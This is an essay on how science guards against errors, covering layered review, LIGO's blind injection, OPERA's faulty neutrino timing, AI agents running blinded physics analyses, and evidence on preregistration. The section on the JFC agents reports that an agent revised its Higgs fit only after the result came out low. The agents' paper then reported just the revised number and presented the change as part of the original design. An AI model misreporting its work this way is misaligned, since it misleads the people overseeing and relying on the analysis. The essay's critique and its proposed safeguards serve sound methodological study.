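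Suppose a collaboration's draft papers contain 200 errors, and 10 of these come from a shared calibration that no reviewer rechecks. If each of three layers of review independently catches 70% of the other 190, about 5 get through (190 × 0.3³ ≈ 5.1), along with all 10 calibration errors. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the 5 to 1 or 2 but would catch none of the calibration errors.

A second experiment can expose these errors because it has its own detector and calibration. During the search for the Higgs boson in 2012, CMS and ATLAS worked independently so that agreement between them would be more convincing, according to the American Association of Physics Teachers. Disagreement is also informative. For example, CMS's value for the W boson's mass conflicted with CDF's, which had passed CDF's own review.

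Several experiments can agree on a false result. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence for a particle, the Θ⁺, made of four quarks and an antiquark, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Larger studies then found nothing, and physicists concluded that the particle doesn't exist. Junk and Lyons suggest several possible causes, including poor background estimates and selection rules that physicists chose without blinding. Separate detectors don't help much if everyone makes the same kind of mistake in the analysis.

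### LIGO's fake discovery

LIGO and its European partner Virgo tested their whole procedure, from the first alert to a finished paper, by hiding a fake signal in the data. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes the test. During an observing run that ended in October 2010, a few members had permission to secretly add one simulated signal, several or none, and they put a record of their choice in a sealed envelope.

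By September 2010, nobody had directly detected gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time. On 16 September, the detectors recorded what looked like the signal of two very dense objects spiralling into each other. A graduate student who had helped build the alert software recalls in Nautilus that his phone woke him at 2:40 a.m.

Everyone knew that the signal could be fake, but they treated it as real. They asked telescopes to look for an afterglow, searched for faults in the instruments, and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. Another reviewer, who co-chaired the review of the source's estimated properties, writes in *Big Dig* that the job included organizing searches for possible errors. The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and an independent committee rechecked the work. The collaboration's members then voted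 unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The paper's title called the source a pair of black holes, but the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star, in a different part of the sky. The team had used old software with an outdated signal model and a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these problems, they recovered the right values.

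The reviewers could hardly have caught this, because the mistakes were in the signal itself. But a real signal could mislead them similarly if their model of how such objects merge were wrong. The test also showed that the collaborations could recognise a strong signal and produce a finished paper about it in six months. It didn't show how often they would approve a false discovery caused by noise or a broken instrument, because the signal the analysts found was really present in the detectors.

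*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a simulated merger, planted in an earlier round, that passed every software and statistical test. A data-quality rule vetoed it because the ground near one detector had been shaking. Such rules prevent false alarms, but they can also reject a real discovery, and planting a signal is a good way to find out whether they would.

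The collaborations removed the 2010 signal from the data for their published search, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011). When the first real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, they had a written detection procedure to follow. Its first step required a formal case for the detection, which they presented about a month later in *GW150914 Detection Case* (LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration, 2015).

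### OPERA's early neutrinos

The OPERA collaboration, which ran an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported a false result that nobody had planted. In September 2011, it announced that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would. The stated uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds. If the result was right, the neutrinos had broken the speed limit that modern physics depends on.

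OPERA's physicists had spent months checking their result. They knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond, and outside specialists had checked the link between the clocks at the two ends. The physicists had also worked blind, using outdated timing corrections from 2006 until the analysis was ready, which kept them from steering it towards the speed of light. They then put in the current corrections and got 1,048.5 − 987.8 = 60.7 nanoseconds. However, any error in the current corrections caused an equal error in this result.

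Some members declined to sign the paper because they thought its release was premature and wanted more checks. That autumn, CERN sent neutrinos in much shorter pulses so that OPERA could time them individually. Twenty neutrinos gave nearly the same result. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the original pulses, but the new measurement relied on the same clock and cables.

Over the winter, OPERA's physicists rechecked the timing equipment and found that the fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal to the underground clock was not fully screwed in. The loose connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. They also found that the clock ran slightly fast, which made the neutrinos look about 15 nanoseconds late. Together, the two faults explain an apparent lead of about 58 nanoseconds (73 − 15), almost the whole effect.

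A neighbouring detector, LVD, helped show when the cable problem had begun. Some muons from cosmic rays pass almost horizontally through both LVD and OPERA, so the difference between the two recorded times should stay the same on average. That difference shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and shifted back after the physicists fixed the cable. In 2012, OPERA, LVD and two other experiments at Gran Sasso all found that neutrinos arrived at the expected time. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator had resigned that March, after a vote showed how divided the collaboration was.

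OPERA's leaders presented the announcement as a request for scrutiny and offered no theory to explain the result. Asking for help was reasonable after months of failing to find a mistake. But outsiders couldn't inspect the cable, and the muon data had been available in the same laboratory for years. The members who wanted more checks were right that useful ones remained. OPERA should have asked neighbouring experiments for help before announcing the result.

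### Delay, conformity and the missing evidence

Junk and Lyons say that layered review can take several months or even years, though a collaboration can speed it up for an important result if enough people put in the effort. They point out that physicists can wait because the laws of nature will still be true next year, while people can die if a drug trial is delayed.

Review can also encourage conformity. Junk and Lyons warn that a collaboration may fall into "group-think" by repeating the same arguments to itself. Members may also be reluctant to dissent, since those who take their names off a paper give up credit for a result they may have spent years making possible. Outside criticism would help, but collaborations keep unfinished results confidential, so rivals usually see the work only after the collaboration has agreed on it.

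It is hard to say how many errors these checks prevent. CMS claims that its scrutiny is thorough enough that journals reject none of its papers, but journals also accepted the faulty protein structures and cancer classifiers. Junk and Lyons, both experienced physicists, say that internal review often catches mistakes such as a missing calibration factor. Their testimony is useful, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

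A controlled comparison would need similar papers that skipped some layers of review, and collaborations have good reasons not to publish those. Comparing physics with other fields wouldn't isolate the effect of review, because particle physicists also use blinding and demand much stronger evidence before they claim a discovery. It would be more practical to plant known mistakes in an analysis, much as LIGO planted a signal, and count how many each layer catches.

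## Can AI agents work under blinding and staged review?

Physicists at MIT and CERN have copied much of this procedure into a system of AI agents called Just Furnish Context, or JFC. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) reports ten analyses that JFC ran on public data from CERN experiments. A physicist sets the goal in a prompt, and the agents then plan the analysis, write the code, review each other's work and draft the paper. Only the full unblinding needs human approval. Moreno and colleagues present the results as a demonstration and haven't checked most of them as strictly as they would check their own publications.

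JFC consists mostly of written instructions for Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the six analyses with published numbers. An orchestrator agent gives each task to a new subagent that has no memory of earlier work and receives only the files it needs. A log records decisions and failed attempts so later subagents don't repeat them.

### Simulated data, then a tenth of the real data, then all of it

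The signal region is the part of the data where the result would show up. JFC's agents are supposed to work without it until late in the project:

| Phase | What happens | Share of the signal region in use |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The agents survey two or three published analyses, propose selection rules and define the signal region | None |
| Exploration and processing | They inspect the other data, select events and estimate backgrounds | None |
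| Expected results | They run the whole fit on simulated data, and add fake signals to see whether the fit recovers them | None |
| Partial unblinding | They run the fit on a random sample of the real data | 10% |
| Human decision | A physicist approves the full unblinding, asks for changes or stops the project | 10% |
| Full unblinding | The agents run the fit on everything and compare the result with the earlier ones | 100% |
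| Documentation | They write the final report | 100% |

The 10% sample can expose a breakdown, such as a fit that doesn't converge, before anyone sees the full result. Moreno and colleagues think the physicist can also raise concerns about the method at this point without biasing the result. That depends on how much the sample gives away. In their Higgs boson analysis, the statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the data grow, is 0.23 for the full dataset. The systematic uncertainty, which comes from things like calibration and background models, is 1.10. With a tenth of the data, the statistical part grows by √10 to about 0.73. If the systematic part stays the same, the total uncertainty is:

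√(0.73² + 1.10²) ≈ 1.32

The full dataset gives about 1.12, so the sample is nearly as informative as all the data. A physicist who asks for changes after seeing the sample already has a fair idea of the answer.

### The review panel

At the main stages of JFC, several agents review the work separately. The physics reviewer sees only the original prompt and the work. JFC deliberately withholds the methodology documents, the checklists and all earlier feedback from this agent, so it has to judge the analysis as an outside referee would. A critical reviewer gets the documents and checks the work against them line by line. A third agent suggests improvements, and others check the plots, the citations and the layout.

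An arbiter then reads all the reviews and either passes the work, sends it back or refers it to a human. Its verdict is binding, so the agents must fix every blocking fault before they can continue. The arbiter can't downgrade automatic red flags, which include negative event counts, efficiencies above 100% and fits that didn't converge. These rules are a sensible answer to a problem Kirgis and colleagues saw, where an agent gave its reviewer's decisive objection no special weight.

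Running this process is cheap, because an analysis takes roughly ten hours on a subscription that costs about $200 a month, and most phases pass after one or two rounds of review. The price doesn't include the time physicists must spend checking the result.

The panel did catch a serious overclaim. One analysis mapped how particle jets split in electron-positron collisions, apparently for the first time. In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced this significance to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the agents had to withdraw the claim.

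Another fault is more worrying because it was in a checking tool. In the Higgs analysis, the agents wrote their own goodness-of-fit test, which measures how well a model describes the data, but implemented it wrongly. Every fit came out near-perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. A valid test of a correct model gives a p-value that high only about once in a hundred tries, so a series of them should have raised suspicion. Moreno and colleagues list very bad fits as a red flag, but not fits that are too good. The agents eventually switched to a standard test, and the main fit passed narrowly with a p-value of 0.065.

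Other significant errors stayed in the finished reports, including a contaminated model of one background. The agents had listed most of these errors as limitations without fixing them, which Moreno and colleagues consider the most characteristic feature of how the agents work. Nobody planted known errors to see how many the panel would find, so its catch rate is unknown. The reviewers all run on the same model as the agent that did the analysis, so they may miss the same errors.

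### Nine results and their error bars

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published values. Eight were within two standard deviations. These are five of the nine:

| Quantity | Published value | Agents' value | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.1638 ± 0.0402 | −0.6 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | −3.4 |
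| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.864 ± 0.171 | −0.7 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1064 ± 0.0198 | −0.6 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

The agents' large error bars make it easy to agree with the published values, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Their uncertainty on the number of neutrino types is about 21 times the published uncertainty. Their value for the strength of the strong force is almost 10% too low but still counts as compatible. Some of this is due to the public datasets, which are incomplete and lack some of the calibrations that the original physicists had.

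The only clearly wrong result is the width of the Z boson, which is related to how quickly the particle decays. In their report, the agents attribute the error to a selection efficiency that they hadn't fully corrected at some collision energies. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't correct the result.

### The Higgs result that moved after unblinding

The Higgs analysis looks for Higgs bosons that decay into two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. It measures signal strength, where 1 is the rate the Standard Model predicts and 0 means no signal. The first unblinded fit gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then changed how the fit handled one background and got 1.20 ± 1.13.

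Moreno and colleagues describe the change as a correction. Collisions that produce top quarks can look like the signal, so the fit has to estimate how many of them are in the sample. At first the fit took this number from simulation and let it vary by 35%, a margin that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. The agent had also measured this background directly in a control region, a separate set of collisions that contains many top quarks, but hadn't connected that measurement to the fit. The control region had only 0.653 ± 0.078 times as many top-quark events as the simulation predicted. Once the fit used this measurement, it attributed fewer events to top quarks and more to Higgs bosons, so the signal strength went up.

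Basing the background estimate on a measurement is probably better physics than using an arbitrary margin. A second implementation of the final model, in CMS's own statistical software, reproduced the result, which shows that the agents computed the fit correctly. But that implementation includes the same choice about top quarks, so it can't show that the choice was sound.

The problem is when the agent made the change. The control region is outside the signal region, so the agent could have included it in the fit before unblinding, but it did so only after the result came out low. The result of 0.34 was not a sign that anything was wrong, because it is (1 − 0.34) / 1.20 = 0.55 standard deviations below the expected value. If the true signal strength is 1, chance alone would produce a result at least that far away 58% of the time.

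The agent might not have gone back to the top-quark background if the first result had been 1.20. In that case, it did what Barlow's physicists did and kept fixing real faults until the answer looked right. Blinding is meant to prevent this. If someone still finds a fault after unblinding, freezing the analysis beforehand at least makes the change visible.

Moreno and colleagues publish both numbers and say that a human reviewer should check this kind of sensitivity. But the agents also wrote a short paper about the analysis, in which they report only the second number, present the control region as part of the design, and say that the result "lands directly on" the published CMS value. Someone who read only that paper would not know that the result had changed.

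The protocol is weakest once the full result is unblinded. A full panel reviews the 10% result, but only the critical reviewer and the plot checker review the full result before the final write-up. Moreno and colleagues describe no rule for changes the agents make after the full unblinding.

Some evidence suggests that the agents don't always steer towards the expected answer. They reported a width for the Z boson that was 3.4 standard deviations from a value they could have looked up. When Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis with Claude Fable 5, it reported a negative signal strength, though the result was still compatible with the predicted value of 1. But they ran the analysis only once with each model.

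Researchers could test this better by giving some copies of the agent a first result of 0.34 and others 1.00, with everything else unchanged. If the copies that see 0.34 revise the top-quark background more often than the others, the result is influencing their search for errors.

### Telling an agent not to look

JFC blinds its agents by instruction. Every agent is told to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved", but Moreno and colleagues describe no technical barrier that would stop an agent from doing so. The prompt includes the location of the data, and the agent that runs the 10% fit apparently draws the sample itself, which would let it read the other 90% too. The stop before full unblinding also depends on an AI agent, the orchestrator.

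Moreno and colleagues don't report any violations, but they do report that agents ignore instructions buried in a long context, for example by setting font sizes in plots after being told repeatedly not to. An agent opening a file too early is much harder to notice than a wrong font in a finished plot. It could easily happen by accident, say if the agent printed a summary of the whole dataset to check that it had loaded.

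The Muon g-2 physicists didn't have to trust themselves in this way, because people outside the collaboration controlled the clock. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to agents. Its team includes all six people who wrote the JFC paper. An agent has up to seven and a half hours to develop an analysis on one public set of simulated data, and it can search the web for methods. The evaluators then freeze its code and run it offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets, which differ in their true values and in how the simulated detector behaves. An agent that simply reports the known Higgs mass of 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the evaluators have set the mass to 115 GeV.

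The scoring also deals with oversized error bars. Suppose an agent reports a value with uncertainty σ, an expert's analysis of the same dataset has uncertainty σ_ref, and the agent's value is z of its own standard deviations from the truth. The penalty is:

ln(σ / σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

An agent's z is large if it claims too much precision, and its σ is large if it hedges. If an agent's error bars accurately reflect its errors but are three times as wide as the expert's, the average penalty is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. With the formula Novák and colleagues use to convert penalties to scores, this agent would get one ninth of the expert's score, all else being equal. A simple comparison in standard deviations, like the one for JFC, would have counted its results as a success.

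Across four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. So the best current agents can produce an analysis that works on data they have never seen, but it is usually much less precise or less reliable than an expert's.

This benchmark works because the evaluators know the true values, which nobody knows in a real measurement. But a collaboration could require an agent's code to pass a similar test before running it on real data. The test would miss any flaw in the simulation, since the public and sealed datasets would both contain it.

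### When the model already knows the answer

Even when the data are hidden, an agent can get the expected result from its training or its instructions. JFC requires its agents to survey published analyses. The Higgs prompt named two CMS papers on the same decay, and the prompt for an earlier analysis stated the published number of neutrino types.

One option is to forbid the agent to use the known answer. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce a published simulation study for a proposed collider, with instructions not to consult the published values or tune its work to match them. The study calculates I₃, a number physicists use to test whether two particles are correlated more strongly than classical physics allows. The researchers fixed the definitions, selection rules and random seeds before they evaluated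 the main run of 200,000 simulated collisions, and compared the results with the published ones only afterwards. All four values agreed to within 2%, and nobody adjusted the analysis after the comparison.

Gao and colleagues rightly decline to call this blinding, because nothing prevented the agent from looking. The agent's first task was to read a local copy of a paper, apparently the study it had to reproduce, and work out the method. If so, the published values were probably in the same file. Freezing the analysis rules out adjustments after the comparison, but it doesn't show that those values had no influence on the agent's earlier choices. The four values also come from overlapping sets of collisions, so they are not four separate successes.

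The same project contains a better test of the procedure, on a question with no published answer. An early sample of 1,000 collisions suggested that one selection step shifted I₃ by 0.66. The agent and its supervisors treated this striking number as something to check. With the final definitions and all 200,000 collisions, the shift was only 0.043 ± 0.019.

A stronger option is to hide what the data are about, and *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. A program replaces every name in the data with a code such as Gene_088, using the same code for a gene in every table. The researcher looks for other columns that could reveal a gene's identity and removes them or makes them less precise. The masked data and the same data with real names then go to separate fresh sessions of the same language model. Comparing the two answers shows how much the names affected them.

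Cuccarese tried this by asking Claude to choose the 20 best drug targets from lists of 100 genes, using only the data provided. In colorectal cancer, the cancer gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth when masked as Gene_088. When Claude could see the name, it justified its choice by pointing to existing drugs, which weren't in the data. Across four types of cancer, masking changed an average of 16% of the top 20. The masked and unmasked runs recovered the same number of targets that already have approved drugs. In a second test, Claude picked 20 undervalued companies from the S&P 500, and masking changed 35% of the picks.

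These percentages probably overstate the effect of the names. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, and Cuccarese doesn't report how much two runs with the real names would differ. He ran each cancer comparison only once, with one model. The masking was also incomplete. He notes that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, yet the masked data for Gene_088 included a rate of 42.1%. Still, the model's reference to drugs that weren't in the data is direct evidence that it used outside knowledge after being asked not to.

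Cuccarese doesn't claim that masked answers are better. Drugs against KRAS do exist, and knowing that is useful. The protocol shows researchers how much an answer depends on such knowledge, which is hard to judge from the answer alone.

Masking can also take away knowledge that an agent needs. *JockeyBench* (2026) tests agents on forecasting horse races. When its developers hid what the data fields meant, the average score, a logarithmic measure of forecasting gains, fell by 0.011 for Claude Opus 5, 0.063 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of that loss may have occurred because the agents could no longer apply legitimate expertise about racing. The developers also acknowledge that an agent that had memorised the racing calendar could in principle still identify the race.

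*JockeyBench* has a more reliable safeguard for some of its agents, which write a forecasting program that then runs without a language model. An agent that remembers who won a race can use that knowledge only by writing it into the program, where an auditor can find it.

### What it takes to blind an agent

Someone other than the agent has to hold the data. The signal region is stored where the agent can't read it, and the agent submits code to a harness, which runs the code and returns only approved outputs. Error messages and plots need the same control, since code can print a hidden number into either. Withholding the data matters more for agents than for people, because a physicist would have to remove a secret offset deliberately, while an agent with access to the raw data might write a new fit without the offset simply because it was debugging.

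The harness should also hide the known answer as far as it can. Replacing names with codes works for genes and companies, but it wouldn't help in the Higgs analysis, where the expected signal strength is 1 regardless of the particle's name. The harness could instead add a secret offset to the signal strength, as particle physicists already do. If the agent needs published papers for their methods, a separate agent could prepare copies with the results removed.

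At unblinding, the harness should record the time, the exact version of the code, who approved the step and everything the agent had seen by then. JFC keeps such a log, with timestamps and the human's decision. But a log is better evidence if the agents can't write to it. An automatic record of file access would show whether any of them had opened the blinded data early.

Finally, there has to be a rule for changes after unblinding. Agents make a strict rule practical because a new copy of an agent has never seen the result. The harness could show this copy the two treatments of the top-quark background, without the resulting signal strengths, and ask which is better. If the copy prefers the control region, the change goes ahead and the paper reports both signal strengths, 0.34 and 1.20, as Bernauer and colleagues recommend for human teams.

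## Do preregistration and analysis plans reduce false findings?

Instead of working blind, researchers can preregister their choices before they see any data, which leaves a public record that others can compare with the finished paper. How much this restrains them depends on the kind of record, because people use the word "preregistration" for three different things:

| Form | What researchers commit to in advance | What they can still decide later |
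|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The purpose and design of the study and its main outcomes, sometimes in a few words | Most of the analysis, and whether to publish |
| Analysis plan | The exact outcomes, exclusions and statistical tests | Anything the plan leaves open, and whether to publish |
| Registered Report | A full plan, which a journal reviews and accepts before the results exist | Anything the plan leaves open |

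Researchers who register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry for medical trials, have to list its design and its primary and secondary outcomes. The American Economic Association has run a registry for randomised trials in economics since 2013. An analysis plan is optional there. About half of the researchers attach one, according to *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024). In psychology, preregistration normally includes a plan. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many economists don't realise how little a registry entry commits anyone to.

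They give the example of a trial that registers its outcome as "health outcomes" when it could have registered "incidence of cardiac arrest". If the researchers test a drug that does nothing and measure ten unrelated health outcomes, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is about 40%, as in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations. Any such result will match the registry entry.

If they register cardiac arrest instead, they have only one outcome to test. But they can still count arrests over one year or three, include or exclude patients who stopped taking the drug, and adjust for age or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible analyses. These overlap, so the risk of a false positive is lower than with eight independent tests, but still above 5%. To bring it down to 5%, the researchers have to pick one analysis in advance, such as arrests within one year among everyone assigned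 to either group, with no adjustment for age.

### Do studies with advance commitments find less?

Researchers rarely know which published findings are false, so most studies of preregistration count positive findings instead. We would expect fewer positive findings if preregistration prevents p-hacking, but a drop could have other causes.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

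Kaplan and Irvin also found evidence of how registration might have caused this. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 trials could have claimed success, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the twelve. That is 48% to 56% of the trials, about the same as before 2000.

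But the registered trials were all later trials, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They can't rule out that better routine care left less room for improvement, or that the institute's closer involvement in later trials mattered.

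A difference in what the trials measured doesn't seem to explain the drop, although the earlier trials more often measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, seven of the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths, strokes or other clinical events found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

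A bigger problem is that "registered" here means registered before publication, not necessarily before the trial started. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them after they had begun. Late registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but the comparison is a less clean test of advance commitment than it seems.

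*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers in the field. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose that a share t of researchers' hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant anyway. The share of positive results is then:

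0.80t + 0.05(1 − t)

If studies detect 80% of real effects and have a 5% false-positive rate, only 80% of them would give positive results even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to be right almost always and run studies that almost never miss an effect. The 44% rate for Registered Reports is easier to believe, since it would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses are true.

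The format may not have caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose Registered Reports to test risky hypotheses or to repeat findings they already doubt. The format also combines a fixed plan, early criticism of the methods and a promise to publish. The promise alone could produce much of the gap, because it brings into print negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects less publication bias, fewer false positives or both.

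### A registry entry compared with a full plan

Brodeur and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of an analysis plan from that of preregistration alone. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of these trials, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking using the z-score, an estimate divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level when its z-score is above 1.96 (or below −1.96). Without p-hacking or selective publication, the number of results should not jump suddenly at that threshold. A surplus just past it suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, or that journals rejected results that fell short.

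Registration alone made almost no difference. Among results near the line, the share above it was two percentage points lower in preregistered trials, well within the range of chance (p = 0.449). Among preregistered trials, however, the share was about ten points lower for those with an analysis plan than for those without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one:

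| Trials | Significant results were this many times as likely to be published |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

This is weaker evidence for plans than it seems. Trials with a plan had significantly fewer results just above the significance threshold than registered trials without one, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. If plans prevent p-hacking, trials with plans should also have fewer of these results than unregistered trials. The registered trials without plans may be the unusual group. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some researchers may register as little as they can in order to look credible. Researchers also choose whether to write a plan, and careful ones may be more likely to do so.

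The gap appeared at the 5% threshold but not at 10%, and Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis in advance. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended. Only 29 articles would have qualified if registration had to come before the trial began.

Lakens and others who study scientific methods would ideally like a randomised experiment. *Scientific reform* describes one in which some scientists preregister nothing, others preregister everything and a third group publishes only Registered Reports, and the groups are later compared on how well their theories hold up. It concludes that such a study isn't feasible, so causal claims about research quality are "practically out of reach". A smaller experiment would be possible. Researchers could give many teams the same invented data, ask half of them to write an analysis plan first, and compare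 how often each half gets the wrong answer.

### Departures that nobody mentions

A plan can only restrain researchers if someone checks whether they followed it. In 2015, Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They compared each of the 67 papers with the trial's protocol or, where none was available, its registry entry (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They counted a change as an error only if the paper didn't disclose it, because researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome.

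Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy between the planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

A trial counted towards the 87% if it left out just one of its planned secondary outcomes, of which there were 12 on average, so the figure isn't the share of misleading trials. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether, which is more serious. Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Where researchers had checked which results the switching favoured, it favoured significant ones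 in about half the trials, and the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of their letters, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that require authors to disclose such changes. An editor at *Annals* suggested that switching is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. That may be defensible, but readers can't judge whether a switch affected the results unless they know about it.

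Other fields have the same problem. In the economics articles that Brodeur and colleagues studied, about a third of the results from preregistered trials concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Eight articles contained no registered outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a comparison of social science experiments with their original questionnaires, in which about 70% of the published studies left out some of the outcomes they had measured. In the experiment that compared preregistration with blinding, teams also departed from their plans, though they reported this themselves.

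Rubin (2025) argues that disclosure doesn't solve everything. Suppose a researcher plans a standard test, finds that the data are badly skewed and switches to one that handles skew better. The new test may well be the right one for these data, but the researcher would have kept the old one if the data had looked different. The switch is therefore another forking path, and nobody can calculate the resulting rate of false positives. Rubin concludes that when researchers may depart from the plan, preregistration doesn't help readers judge how hard a test was to pass.

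That conclusion seems too strong. Readers can't work out an exact error rate, but they can see whether the change affected the result if the researcher reports both the planned analysis and the new one. Without a plan, they wouldn't know that the researcher had made a choice.

### The paper that wasn't preregistered as claimed

In November 2023, a paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* seemed to settle the question in favour of preregistration. Four laboratories had looked for new effects in social psychology and related fields, tested 16 of them in larger studies and then repeated the experiments. The researchers reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited preregistration, large samples and open methods. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, announced it under the title *The reforms are working*.

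*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a much larger project published in 2026, attempted to replicate 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded with 55%. The four-laboratory study's 86% is much higher, but all four laboratories used the recommended practices. Without a comparison group, the study couldn't show that these practices were the reason.

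The authors also wrote that "all confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered" (quoted in *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, 2023). This wasn't true. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) reported that the analyses behind the headline figure had not been preregistered. The project had originally set out to test whether effects fade simply because scientists study them, rather than to study replicability.

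The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice lists the false claim about preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024), a computer scientist, reviewed the case for the journal. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, she writes that the retracted paper sometimes counted effects from the pilot studies and sometimes from the later studies, so it was unclear what the 86% referred to. The authors said they had preregistered the pilots too, but she found only a handful of those registrations.

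*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) reports that the retracted paper's authors said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". Jessica is less forgiving, because two reviewers had complained before publication that details of the pilots were missing. A commenter on her post points out that the journal had seen the same complaints and published the paper anyway.

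Neither the paper nor its retraction shows whether preregistration improves replicability. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins reasonably reads the episode as an argument for preregistration, since a real plan might have kept the authors from choosing their measure of replicability after seeing the data. The public project files also allowed critics to prove that the claim of preregistration was false. But the word "preregistered" had been enough for the paper to pass peer review, and only outsiders with time to spare checked the claim against the files.

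### Can a plan rescue a weak theory?

Some critics think preregistration is aimed at the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argue that a plan can't repair a weak theory or a test that doesn't really bear on it. Suppose a researcher predicts that people who take vitamins live longer, registers every step of the analysis and finds exactly that. The result is honestly reported and isn't p-hacked, but people who take vitamins may also be richer and smoke less, so the study is a poor test of whether vitamins lengthen life. Gelman and Loken made a similar complaint about the theory behind Bem's work on extrasensory perception.

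Defenders usually reply that preregistration was only meant to solve a specific problem, and that nobody should expect it to fix science alone. This answers the argument but doesn't address how people use preregistration in practice. Brodeur and colleagues believe many economists treat it as a mark of quality. If readers do this, preregistration can make weak studies look stronger than they are. After the retraction, Jessica thought that researchers should preregister if they find it helpful, but that doing so won't make their results solid.

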